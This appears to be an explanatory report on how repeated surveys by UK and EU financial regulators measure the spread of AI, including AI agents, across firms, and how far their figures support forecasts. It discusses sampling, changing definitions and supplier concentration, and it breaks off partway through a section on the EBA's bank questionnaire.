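# Forecasting the spread of AI in critical sectors from repeated regulator surveys

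## What regulators ask firms about AI, and why the answers are used to forecast

Every year or two, some financial regulators survey the firms they oversee about artificial intelligence. They ask whether a firm uses AI, what for, who supplied it, how much of the business depends on it, and what the firm expects to add over the next few years. The regulators publish the totals. Ministers, central bankers and lawyers then compare the totals from successive rounds to identify a trend, and often base a forecast on it.

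The main British series comes from the Bank of England, the central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. They ran surveys in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and published the fourth, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. The share of responding firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, as the technology news site DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Whether this trend should be extended into a forecast depends on which firms answered each time and what they took "AI" to mean.

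### Supervisors and critical sectors

A supervisor is a public body that monitors individual firms in a sector and can demand information from them, inspect them and order them to change what they do. Strictly speaking, a regulator writes the rules and a supervisor checks that firms follow them, but the same body often does both. Finance usually has two kinds of supervision. Prudential supervisors look at whether a bank or insurer could survive heavy losses. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, does this. Conduct supervisors, such as the FCA, look at whether firms deal honestly with customers and markets.

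Governments call a sector critical when its failure would quickly hurt people who never dealt with the firm that failed. Most lists include finance, health, energy, water, transport and communications, though the boundaries vary. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) gives finance, energy, telecoms, cloud services (rented computing power) and digital infrastructure as examples.

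### Why the speed of adoption matters to them

A faulty AI tool bought by one bank harms that bank and its customers, but if most banks buy the tool from the same company, they all have the fault on the same day. Firms often rent their AI, or the computers it runs on, from a handful of suppliers. In the 2026 UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites an October 2025 cloud outage that hit numerous financial firms at once. That was a cloud failure rather than an AI failure, but a similar outage would also stop any AI tools running on the affected cloud.

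Similar models can also cause trouble even when they work as designed. If many trading firms build their systems on the same model and the same data, bad news can lead them all to sell the same assets within minutes. The resulting price drop can then prompt the systems to sell more. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists such "market correlations" among the main dangers of AI in finance. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, raised a similar concern about many AI agents responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

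Supervisors struggle to measure this danger directly. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), few collected data on AI-related market correlations, while a large majority collected data on adoption. Because adoption data is more widely available, the adoption count often serves as a rough proxy for the risk. It is a poor one in some respects, since eighty firms using eighty different models are safer than forty firms sharing one.

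Rules can also take years to write, so a regulator who starts drafting today has to forecast how widely firms will be using AI when the drafting ends. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives the dates for the UK's regime for "critical third parties", meaning outside suppliers whose failure could destabilise the financial system. Parliament granted the powers in 2023. The regulators issued final rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. Oversight of the first four suppliers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) began on 13 July 2026, about three years after Parliament granted the powers. Between the 2022 and 2026 surveys, the reported share of financial firms using AI rose by 28 percentage points.

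Forecasts of AI adoption help supervisors decide how many AI specialists to hire, which suppliers to bring under oversight next, and which kinds of firm to visit first. These decisions depend on how many firms will be using AI, and for what, in two or three years. Forecasts matter less for the wording of rules, because UK regulators write rules that do not mention particular technologies and that focus on outcomes, such as whether customers come to harm. Such rules apply whatever the level of adoption, and the Adoption Plan reports that firms strongly prefer them to a special regime for AI.

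The regulators have forecasting in mind. The FCA describes the 2024 survey report as an overview of "the use and projected use of AI", and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) told its clients that answers to the 2026 survey would help build a longer-term picture of adoption.

### The terms, with one made-up sector

The vocabulary is easier to follow with an example. Imagine a supervisor that oversees 200 insurers and sends them all a questionnaire.

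If 100 of the 200 use any AI, the *breadth* of adoption, which economists call the extensive margin, is 50%. *Depth*, the intensive margin, is how much AI those 100 use and how important the work is. An insurer that uses AI to summarise meetings counts the same for breadth as one that uses it to price every motor policy, but the second insurer's adoption is much deeper.

Supervisors usually measure how deeply a firm uses AI by asking it to count its *AI systems*, or *use cases*. Each system is one application that the firm reports, such as a tool that flags suspicious claims. Supervisors may also ask for each system's *materiality*, the firm's own rating of how much the system matters to its business and finances. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), this rating could take into account the number of customers a model applies to, its weight in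 business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. General business surveys measure depth differently. The chapters of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) treat the proportion of businesses using AI separately from the percentage of staff who use it, how often they do, and what the business spends.

If breadth among the insurers climbs to 90% over the years and stays there because 20 very small insurers see no use for AI, then 90% is the *ceiling* and the sector is *saturated*. Those 20, along with the insurers that adopted AI just before the climb stopped, are the *laggards*. Adoption of a new technology often follows an *S-curve*, slow at first, then fast, then flattening towards the ceiling.

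Each round of the questionnaire is a *wave*, so the 2024 UK survey is one wave and the 2026 survey is the next. If the supervisor surveys the same insurers every time, it has a *panel*. If a different set of insurers answers each time, it has a *repeated cross-section*.

That difference can make AI use appear to spread when no firm has changed what it does. Suppose nine in ten large insurers and three in ten small ones use AI, and none starts or stops between waves. If 40 large and 60 small insurers answer the first wave, the supervisor counts 36 plus 18 users, or 54%. If 60 large and 40 small insurers answer the second, the count is 54 plus 12, or 66%. Measured breadth rises by twelve points only because the mix of respondents changed. The UK surveys are repeated cross-sections, with 118 responses in 2024 and 196 in 2026, and the regulators themselves cautioned that differences in respondents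 and scope limit direct comparison. The surveys are also voluntary, which can introduce *non-response bias*, the error that arises when firms that answer differ from firms that do not. For example, an insurer that doesn't use AI may see little point in responding.

### What a forecaster wants to know

Comparing the breadth of AI use across survey waves shows how fast AI is spreading. Two waves are enough to estimate the rate, but it takes at least three to see whether the rate is rising or falling, which is more useful for a forecast.

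Nobody can observe the ceiling on the share of firms using AI until that share has stopped rising for a while. Until then, the best hint in a survey is usually the question about plans. In 2024, 75% of responding UK firms used AI and a further 10% planned to within three years, which left 15% with no stated intention of using it. That makes 85% a possible first guess at the ceiling, but a firm without plans today can easily have them next year.

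To predict which firms will adopt AI last, forecasters need the answers broken down by type and size of firm. The Bank of England and the FCA sorted the 2024 respondents into six groups, and the share using AI ranged from 95% among insurers to 57% among a mixed group of exchanges, payment firms and other providers of market infrastructure. This is the question a voluntary survey is least suited to answer, since the firms furthest behind may also be the least likely to reply.

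Once nearly every firm says it uses AI, a supervisor learns more from the number of systems, their materiality, and how much they do without a person checking.

### What "AI" has meant from one wave to the next

The word has shifted under the surveys. The 2019 and 2022 UK waves were about *machine learning*: software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions, where older software followed rules that a programmer wrote out by hand. A typical example is a model that scores each card payment for the likelihood of fraud. In 2024 the regulators changed the survey's name to artificial intelligence, defined AI broadly as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and added questions on *generative AI*. By the Financial Stability Board's definition, generative AI produces new material of its own (a paragraph, a picture, a piece of software) by drawing on patterns it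 picked up from its training data. Chatbots and coding assistants are the familiar kind. (The 2024 questions were mostly about foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath such tools.)

The 2026 wave added questions about AI *agents*, which are systems that work towards a goal by taking steps themselves, such as looking things up, running software or sending a message, with varying degrees of human approval. The regulators asked firms to sort their agents by how much freedom they had, from supporting a human's decision, to acting within fixed rules, to starting and carrying out actions with little real-time oversight. Among firms that gave detailed answers, most had agents that supported human decisions, and only 2% had any that acted with little real-time oversight.

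A "yes" in 2022 generally meant that a firm had built or bought a predictive model, while a "yes" in 2026 can mean that its staff have a writing assistant. Some of the rise in breadth is probably because it has become easier for a firm to answer "yes". How much this matters depends on what one is forecasting. Someone worried about bad credit models should discount the writing assistants heavily, but someone worried about shared suppliers should count every one, because firms mostly rent these tools from the same few companies.

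Comparing countries is even harder because their authorities define AI differently. Of those that answered the Financial Stability Board, some use the OECD's definition or the one in the EU's AI Act, others have written their own, and a few have no specific definition.

### Nearly all of it is finance, and governments already lean on it

Nearly all the regulator surveys that repeat are in finance, probably partly because financial supervisors have collected regular returns from firms for decades and can easily add a questionnaire. Even in finance the practice is new. The 28 authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board came from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of the supervisors' data collection was voluntary for firms and ad hoc, though some followed a regular timetable. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published any totals. Governments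 have much less data for planning outside finance, but the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) still covers six other parts of the UK economy, including clean energy and life sciences.

The Financial Services AI Adoption Plan, which the Treasury published on 14 July 2026, is an example of how survey figures get into policy. Its writers, Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan, are technology executives at Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group. The government had appointed them as unpaid "AI Champions" that January. They made ten recommendations, on subjects from clearer guidance for firms to payments by AI agents, and the government accepted those addressed to it. Several are based on the expectation that adoption will keep growing. For instance, Rees and Dhawan want the government and regulators to assess the big AI and cloud suppliers for formal oversight, so that the risks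 are monitored "as adoption scales". None of the ten includes a target for the share of firms using AI or an estimate of when growth might level off.

The Plan gives the regulators' 75% adoption figure close to a much lower one from a government survey of businesses in early 2025. That survey found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. Rees and Dhawan explain the gap between the two figures by size, since large firms adopt at more than twice the rate of small ones, and size must explain a good part of it. But the choice of figure matters a great deal to anyone designing help for small firms, and the larger one tends to be quoted publicly without the other. The government's announcement of the Champions' appointment, *AI Champions appointed to help City safely seize AI opportunities*, put the figure at "around three-quarters of UK financial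 firms", although the survey had found three-quarters of the 118 firms that replied.

The 75% was also 20 months old when the Plan came out. Firms could still answer the next survey until the end of that July, and the new figure of 86% followed in October. The government has since extended the Champions' appointments to the end of July 2027, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt extends appointment of Financial Services AI Champions*, so they will still be carrying out the Plan after the regulators have replaced its starting figure.

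## The UK finance surveys of 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA have published four waves of their survey in seven years. The early figures come from two Bank of England reports, both titled *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019 and 2022). From each wave to the next, the regulators changed which firms they surveyed, how they defined AI, or both.

| Published | Firms invited | Firms answering | What the questions covered | Share using AI |
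|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2019 | Almost 300 | 106 | Machine learning | 67% |
| 11 October 2022 | 168 | 71 | Machine learning, leaving out plain regression | 58% (72% with firms still developing it) |
| 21 November 2024 | No number in the report's methodology | 118 | AI, defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines | 75% |
| 26 October 2026 | Open to all firms | 196, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire | AI and machine learning, including generative AI and agents | 86% |

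In these surveys, the share of respondents using AI fell by nine percentage points between 2019 and 2022, then rose by 17 points by 2024 and another 11 by 2026. The fall probably doesn't reflect an actual decline in use.

### Did AI use fall after 2019?

In 2019 two thirds of respondents told the regulators that they already used machine learning "in some form". The 2022 report led with a different measure, the share of responding firms that were using *or developing* machine learning applications, which was 72%. The regulators compared this with 67% for 2019 and described a continuing increase, but noted that the size and make-up of the sample had changed.

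The 2024 report has a different figure for the same 2022 answers. To show how far current use had risen, the Bank of England reported that 58% of firms were using AI in 2022 and a further 14% were planning to.

The 2022 and 2024 reports give consistent figures for 2022. A chart in the 2022 report shows 18 banks, 12 insurers, eight investment firms, eight market infrastructure and payments firms and five non-bank lenders "using or developing" AI, which is 51 of the 71 respondents, or 72%. The 2024 report's figures of 58% using AI and 14% planning to use it correspond to 41 and ten firms, also 51 in total. The 2024 report therefore seems to have relabelled ten of the "using or developing" firms as "planning". The labels aren't quite equivalent, since a firm with a half-built fraud model is doing more than planning.

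It is therefore unclear which 2022 figure to compare with the 2019 figure of 67%. Use rose by five percentage points over the three years if the 2022 figure is 72%, but fell by nine if it is 58%.

The wording favours the fall, because "already use" suggests current use. The other evidence points to the rise. The regulators had both sets of answers in 2022 and chose to compare 67% with 72%. They also found that 44% of the applications firms reported in 2019 had not yet been deployed, compared with 10% in 2022, though the question had changed somewhat. Some of the "users" of 2019 were therefore probably only experimenting, and in 2022 such firms would have been counted among the ten.

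Both changes are too small to rely on. With 106 answers in one wave and 71 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five or nine points.

The headline figures from the four surveys are 67%, 72%, 75% and 86%, but they aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 figure includes firms still developing their first application and the 2024 figure doesn't. Current use alone was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, so the larger rise came between 2022 and 2024. The headline figures wrongly suggest that AI took off in British finance only after 2024. If firms with plans are counted too, the figure is 72% for 2022 and 85% for 2024.

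The safest course is to start the series in 2022 and treat the 2019 survey as background. That leaves three surveys, spaced roughly two years apart.

### Which firms the 86% describes

In the 2026 wave, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, so a percentage from this wave can describe either group. DIGIT gives the figures on agents for respondents to the full survey, but attributes the 86% to "the wider survey". That probably means 86% of all 196 firms, or about 169, though DIGIT does not say so explicitly. Because 90 of 105 firms also rounds to 86%, the figure alone doesn't show which group it describes.

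Some indirect evidence supports the larger base. Among the 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. A firm can write a policy before it uses any AI, but a group in which 94% have one probably uses AI at a higher rate than 86%. Firms willing to complete a long questionnaire about AI also plausibly have more to report.

The 86% seems to be a share of all 196 firms, but this is worth checking before relying on the figure. If it described only 105 of them, the survey would leave the other 91 firms' use of AI unknown, and the comparison with 75% in 2024 would be much weaker.

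### From an invitation list to an open call

The regulators have recruited firms differently over the years, and the change affects what a rising percentage means.

In 2019 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority sent the survey to almost 300 firms, including banks, insurers, credit brokers, investment managers and electronic money institutions. A little over a third replied.

The 2022 wave is the best documented, and the two regulators drew up separate lists of firms for it. The Bank of England approached 73 firms: 48 that both regulators supervise, 17 that were applying for permission to take deposits, and eight that run market infrastructure. It wanted to cover every type of firm it oversees and a significant share of each type. It also added several firms with small market shares because it considered them advanced in machine learning and wanted to learn about possible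 future developments. The FCA sent the questionnaire to 95 firms, from fund managers and crowdfunding platforms to motor finance providers, and meant its list to be representative of those sectors. The list included firms that had answered in 2019, so the two waves had some respondents in common, but the published totals don't separate them from the other respondents.

Fifty-one of the Bank's 73 firms answered (70%), but only 20 of the FCA's 95 did (21%). The FCA's firms were therefore underrepresented in the results, making up 57% of the invitations but 28% of the answers. No small fintech firms or start-ups replied.

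In the 2022 report, the regulators wrote that the sample was skewed towards larger firms, that firms already using or developing machine learning may have been more likely to respond, and that the findings should not be treated as representative of the whole industry. The skew and any higher response rate among users would tend to raise the measured share of firms using machine learning, as would the Bank's deliberate choice of a few advanced small firms.

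In 2024, 118 firms answered the survey. Fifty were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks, which answered only for their UK operations. The other 31 came from non-bank lending, investment, payments and market infrastructure combined. The 75% that ministers have quoted for "UK financial firms" therefore mainly describes banks and insurers.

In July 2026 the regulators put out an open call for a voluntary online survey, which ran for less than a month, and encouraged every firm to take part (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Burges Salmon). The number of responses rose by two thirds. But when regulators survey a list of firms, they know which ones did not reply and can calculate response rates, such as 70% for one group and 21% for another. An open call has no comparable list, so the firms that did not reply are everyone else in the industry.

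It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the 86%. Firms that are proud of their AI have more reason to answer an open call than firms with none. But firms could evidently answer only the basic questions, which makes it easier for those with little AI to take part. The larger sample may also have included more small firms, which use AI less. If it did, the rise since 2024 understates how much AI use has grown among similar firms.

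In most waves, the regulators have commented on how far the results can be generalised or compared. In 2019 they wrote that the findings were not statistically representative of the UK financial system. In 2024 they were less cautious and presented the 75% adoption figure simply as "an increase" on the 2022 figures. In 2026 they were cautious again, warning against direct comparison and describing the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Even so, most people who quote the series treat it as a trend.

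### A broader definition catches older models too

The switch from "machine learning" to "AI" made it easier for a firm to answer yes, only partly because of generative AI. The 2022 definition of machine learning excluded "simple linear regression", which the regulators took to mean any regression without certain techniques for choosing or shrinking variables.

That exclusion matters because insurers have long priced policies with generalised linear models, regression methods that estimate, for example, how a driver's age and postcode affect the expected cost of claims. The 2022 definition would have excluded these models in their plain form. The 2024 definition covers computer systems that can perform tasks showing learning, decision-making or problem solving, and the 2024 report includes generalised linear models among the types that firms listed. An insurer could therefore have changed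 its answer from "no" to "yes" while using the same pricing model, though it is unknown how many did.

Generative AI probably explains less of the rise from 2022 to 2024 than one might guess. Foundation models made up 17% of the use cases firms reported in 2024, while gradient boosting, the most common type of model, made up 32%. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and banks used it to score loans and spot fraud long before chatbots. So most of the AI firms reported in 2024 was still the kind regulators had asked about in 2022.

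However, this evidence covers systems, whereas breadth counts the firms that use AI. A single chatbot licence makes a firm an AI user, and the firms that joined between 2022 and 2024 may have started that way. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of all reported systems, so the concern that firms can count as users with very little AI is stronger for the latest wave.

### Each wave measured depth in its own way

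The regulators have asked about breadth in roughly the same way each time. With depth they have changed the yardstick from wave to wave.

| Wave | What the regulators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Business areas with live machine learning | Median firm: two |
| 2022 | Stage that each application had reached | 65% deployed across a considerable share of a business area, a further 14% critical to it |
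| 2024 | Use cases per firm, and their materiality | Median firm: nine; 16% of use cases high materiality |
| 2026 | Systems per firm, their materiality, and the autonomy of agents | Almost half of firms with ten or fewer; about 7% high materiality |

"Critical to the business area" in 2022 (14%) and "high materiality" in 2024 (16%) measure different things, although the terms sound alike and the shares are close. A model can be critical to a small department but hardly matter to the bank's finances, and in 2024 firms could take solvency and the number of customers into account. Materiality, rated in both 2024 and 2026, is the only measure of importance that continues from one wave to the next.

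The labels for business areas changed as well. In 2022 the biggest categories were customer engagement, with 28% of applications, and risk management, with 23%. In 2024 the biggest was operations and IT, with 22%, a category that did not appear among the 2022 results. Much of the apparent shift from customer engagement to back-office work could therefore come from relabelling. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is sounder. Operations and IT grew from around 22% to about 31% of systems, and no other area accounted for more than 11%.

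### Nine use cases at the median firm, 49 at a large international bank

In the 2024 report, the overall share of firms using AI gives little information about how they used it. Three quarters of respondents used AI, but the most common use, improving internal processes, had reached only 41% of respondents. Cybersecurity followed at 37% and fraud detection at 33%.

The median respondent had nine use cases, but the median was 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks. Among the firms that used AI, 56% had ten use cases or fewer, while 10% had more than 50. Each of these firms counted equally towards the 75% adoption figure.

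The pattern had changed little by 2026. Almost half of firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The median firm therefore had slightly more than ten, if the figure covers the same kind of firms as in 2024. The ten firms with the most systems held 43% of the total.

If all 196 respondents to the 2026 survey gave a count of their systems, the ten firms with the most AI systems are about 6% of the AI users and had, on average, about 12 times as many systems as the other users. If only the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire gave a count, the ratio is about seven. In both cases, the gap between the heaviest users and the rest is far wider than any gap in breadth.

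Every figure expressed as a share of *systems* also depends heavily on how ten firms keep their records. If one of them has a chatbot that serves legal, marketing and personnel staff, it can enter this as one system or three. In 2022 the regulators told firms to count applications separately if they served different business purposes or had significantly different components, which is sensible but still leaves room for judgement. If a few of the ten firms began listing their AI more thoroughly between waves, perhaps because their supervisors had started asking for inventories, the totals would rise with no change in the work that AI was doing.

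### Many more systems, and a smaller share that matter

Firms rated 16% of their AI use cases as high materiality in 2024 and about 7% in 2026. Wraight reports that the number of high-materiality systems was nevertheless higher in 2026, so the smaller share does not mean that firms have been pulling AI out of important work.

If 7% of the new total is more than 16% of the old one, the new total must be more than twice the old, even allowing for rounding. The number of responding firms grew by only 66%, so the average respondent reported at least a quarter more systems than in 2024, and considerably more if the system counts come only from the 105 firms with full answers.

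This is the clearest evidence in the series that depth of use has grown, but the average depends on the ten heaviest users and on whether the same large banks answered both times.

Most of the growth was in generative AI. Foundation models made up 17% of use cases in 2024, and generative AI made up 56% of a total at least twice as large in 2026. The two categories are not identical, but they overlap enough to say that firms reported at least six times as many of these use cases in 2026. The number of use cases for older kinds of AI seems to have held steady or grown a little.

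The growth of generative AI, which firms tend to use for minor tasks, explains only a small part of the fall in the high-materiality share. In 2024 firms rated 12% of foundation-model use cases as high materiality, which implies about 17% for everything else. If both rates had stayed the same while generative AI grew to 56% of systems, the overall share would have fallen from 16% to about 14%. It fell to 7%, so most of the drop must have come from firms giving lower ratings within both categories, or mainly within generative AI. Firms may have dealt with their most important uses early and added minor ones since. They may also have become stricter about what counts as "high", or a different set of firms may have answered.

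The number of high-materiality systems per firm is less certain than the number of systems. The total number of high-materiality systems reportedly rose, but if it grew by less than two thirds, the average responding firm had fewer of them in 2026 than in 2024.

Firms now buy a much larger share of their important AI systems from outside suppliers. Suppliers provided 17% of all systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Their share of high-materiality systems rose faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. In 2024, bought-in systems were about as likely as those built in-house to be rated high-materiality. The 2026 shares imply that roughly 10% of bought-in systems and 5% of other systems have that rating, which makes bought-in systems nearly twice as likely to have it.

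Firms also know less about third-party AI. In 2026, 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% said the same of AI from third parties. Most (81%) relied on vendor assurances and contracts. For a supervisor who worries about shared suppliers, these figures are more useful than the rise from 75% to 86%.

### Agents at four firms in five, on a short lead

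In the 2026 wave, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, and a further 14% planned to within a year. These figures need the most careful interpretation. The regulators had not asked about agents as a separate category in earlier waves, so there is no trend to report.

The 80% applies to 105 firms, so 84 had agents. The published shares don't show how many of the other 91 respondents did. If none did, 43% of all respondents had agents. If nearly all of the 105 firms use AI, about 65 to 70 of the other 91 do too, and if all of those had agents, the figure would be between 75% and 80%. The true figure is presumably between these extremes.

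Most firms gave their agents little freedom. Of full respondents, 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% had agents with what the regulators call conditional autonomy, where certain actions need a person's approval. Two firms (2%) had broadly autonomous agents.

The 2% figures in the 2024 and 2026 reports measure different things, so they don't show that autonomy has stood still. The 2024 figure is the share of use cases with fully autonomous decision-making, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The questions also covered different technology. A fraud model that blocks a card payment without human approval could count as fully autonomous under the 2024 question, but it would not be an agent in the 2026 sense. This older kind of automation was already common in 2024, when 55% of use cases had some degree of automated decision-making.

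The tasks firms use agents for are probably a better guide to depth of adoption than the 80% figure. The most widely deployed types helped staff with general office work and with writing software. Only 16% of full respondents used agents to communicate with customers automatically. Even counting plans for the following year, no more than 9% used them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

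As with AI generally, a large share of firms say they use agents, but only a small share let them do anything that could quickly cause harm. One change to permission settings can be enough to let an agent that drafts emails send payments, and a survey every two years would be slow to detect that.

### Which firms lead, and which lag

The sector shares from the 2024 wave come from small groups of firms. The insurers' 95% is 18 firms out of 19, and the international banks' 94% is 17 out of 18, so one different answer would have put either group at 100% or below 90%. The 57% for market infrastructure, payments and similar firms comes from fewer than 31 firms, because that group and two others of the six had 31 firms in total.

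Insurers and international banks raised the overall share of firms using AI. Together they accounted for 37 of the 118 responses and about 35 of the roughly 88 firms that used AI. About two thirds of the remaining 81 firms used it.

The surveys reveal less about why some firms lag than about how many use AI. In 2022 many of the firms that did not use machine learning told the regulators that it was not a priority given the size, scope or focus of their business. A small firm with a narrow business can reasonably decide that it has no use for AI, and may hold out for years. But the firms gave that answer in October 2022 at the latest, before cheap writing and coding assistants were widely available, so a firm that saw no use for a credit model then may well see a use for a chatbot.

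Firms with fewer AI applications sometimes depend on them more. In the 2022 survey, non-bank lenders described 42% of their applications as critical to a business area, compared with 25% for market infrastructure, payments and similar firms, 15% for insurers, 12% for banks and none for investment firms. Banks and insurers had the most applications, but a smaller share of them were critical. Only five of the non-bank lenders were using or developing machine learning, so one unusual firm could account for their high figure. A supervisor who looked only at the number of AI systems would visit the big banks first and might miss a small lender whose entire business depends on one credit model.

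### Breadth is running out of room

The UK finance surveys show fairly firmly that, among firms that answer, using some AI was common in 2022 and is now normal. They don't show precisely how fast its use spread. The measured share rose by 17 points and then by 11, over intervals of about two years, but the pool of respondents also grew and changed, and the definition widened. Those changes account for part of each rise, and that part can't be separated using the published totals.

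The share of firms using AI will also soon stop being a useful measure. If 86% of the 196 respondents used AI in 2026, about 27 did not. The next figure will depend largely on whether a couple of dozen firms like these adopt AI and whether they respond to the survey.

Depth of use has far more room to change, but the evidence on it is thinner, as only two waves measured it in comparable terms. Between those waves, the total number of systems at least doubled, mainly because firms added generative AI for modest tasks. The use of AI in work that firms consider highly important also grew, but by an unknown amount. Ten firms have 43% of the systems, so the next figures for depth could depend on a few large banks.

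## Compulsory reporting, fixed panels and the sectors with little data

The UK totals are hard to read as a trend because different firms answer each time and answering is voluntary. Some other supervisors avoid one or both of these problems. The European Central Bank (ECB) collects a yearly return on technology from nearly every large bank in the euro area. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common rules for banks, questions almost the same 85 banks twice a year. Outside banking, there is much less data. US insurance regulators have surveyed four kinds of insurer, but one kind at a time. US hospitals answer a yearly survey about one type of AI. Hardly any surveys are repeated in energy, water, transport and communications.

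### Almost every large bank in the euro area

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, fewer than 120 in all, which it calls significant institutions. Each year it has them fill in templates, known as the short-term exercise, on top of their regular supervisory returns. These templates cover AI among other new technologies. The ECB had answers from 107 banks for 2023 and 110 for 2024.

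So few banks are missing that non-response can barely change the result, and neither can a change in which banks answer. If 80% of the 107 banks used AI in 2023, none of them changed anything, and the three extra banks in 2024 all used it, the measured share would rise by about half a percentage point. Respondents to the UK series change much more from wave to wave, so its measured share could rise much more without any firm changing its use of AI.

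*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported a "strong increase" in AI use among these banks between 2023 and 2024. More of them used AI overall, for credit scoring (estimating how likely a borrower is to repay) and for fraud detection. Because nearly the same banks answered both times, most of the increase must come from banks that started using AI, or at least started describing what they do as AI.

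The change from 2023 to 2024 is the only year-on-year change in the ECB's figures that was measured the same way in both years. For the change from 2022 to 2023, the ECB compared a separate survey on digitalisation, run in 2022, with the 2023 templates. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) shows the two changes in different colours on its slide on adoption rates and explains the switch of data source in a footnote. In 2025 the ECB adjusted the templates, and its annual report on supervision for that year says it "finetuned" the collection to capture technology and innovation better. This may break the series again.

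Over 85% of these large banks were using AI by February 2026, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. If the base is still about 110 banks, at least 94 use AI. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), the speech also described AI moving beyond credit risk and fraud into IT operations, legal analysis and customer service. Measuring the speed of adoption by comparing the 85% with the 2024 share requires allowing for the adjusted templates.

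The ECB can learn more from these returns than outsiders, who see only the totals. Banks report under their own names, so the ECB can follow each one from year to year and see which started using AI, which stopped, and which have never used it. With a named list of at most 16 non-users, it hardly needs to forecast which banks will lag, because it can ask them.

### One large bank in seven scores credit with AI

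AI has spread unevenly across different kinds of work, which the total does not show. Between May and August 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten of them used it for credit scoring, which the ECB put at about 67% of the large banks that reported having such systems in production. Ten used it for fraud detection, about 26% of the equivalent group. These shares imply that more than twice as many large banks had AI in production for fraud detection as for credit scoring.

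Working backwards gives about 15 large banks that scored credit with AI and about 38 that used it to detect fraud, or roughly 14% and 35% of 110 banks. The ECB did not date these counts, but they probably come from the 2024 templates. Most large banks used some AI at the time, but only about one in seven used it to help decide who gets a loan.

These shares also depend on a legal question that was still open in late 2025. Banks have traditionally scored credit with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for estimating the probability of an event such as a default. Singh and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act counts this method as AI. If it does, the share of large banks that use AI for credit scoring could rise from one in seven to a clear majority, even if no bank builds a new model. Otherwise, some banks that reported using AI may have to revise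 their answers.

The workshops suggest that generative AI had not reached credit scoring or fraud detection, since no participating bank used it for either. For credit scoring, banks cited development time, expense and doubts about whether they could trust the results. They relied on established machine learning, mainly methods based on decision trees, and none let a model keep learning on its own once in use. For credit, the models mostly supported a human decision, although some banks automated small retail loans. Singh and colleagues warned against generalising from 13 banks to the whole sector. The warning matters less for credit scoring, since the ten banks were two thirds of all the large banks doing it.

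Forecasters should therefore not expect to learn much about the spread of AI in lending from the spread of chatbots, because the two can move at quite different speeds inside the same bank.

### About 2,000 smaller banks are outside the count

The ECB's templates leave out the euro area's roughly 2,000 smaller banks, which national authorities supervise. The large banks hold most of the assets, so the omission matters little to a supervisor worried about the financial system as a whole, but it makes the data nearly useless for estimating the share of *banks* that use AI. If 40% of the smaller banks used AI, to take an invented figure, the share for all euro area banks would be about 42%, compared with 85% for the large ones.

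The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) warned that the newest AI models, which can find and exploit software flaws very quickly, may widen the gap between large and smaller banks and leave the smaller ones particularly exposed.

Another compulsory source may eventually provide more information about shared suppliers, a risk that the number of AI users measures badly. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, has required banks to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers. In 2025 the ECB collected these registers from the large banks for the first time. It found growing reliance on outside suppliers, concentration on a small number of them (especially cloud companies), and few easy substitutes. The registers cover all technology contracts, so they don't directly measure AI use. But a contract is firmer evidence than a survey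 answer about AI use, and it should appear again in the next year's register if the bank still has it.

### The EBA questions the same 85 banks

The EBA runs its Risk Assessment Questionnaire every spring and autumn. Most of the questions are about profits, funding and loan quality, and a few are about technology. In each of the three waves from spring 2025 to spring 2026, 85 banks answered.

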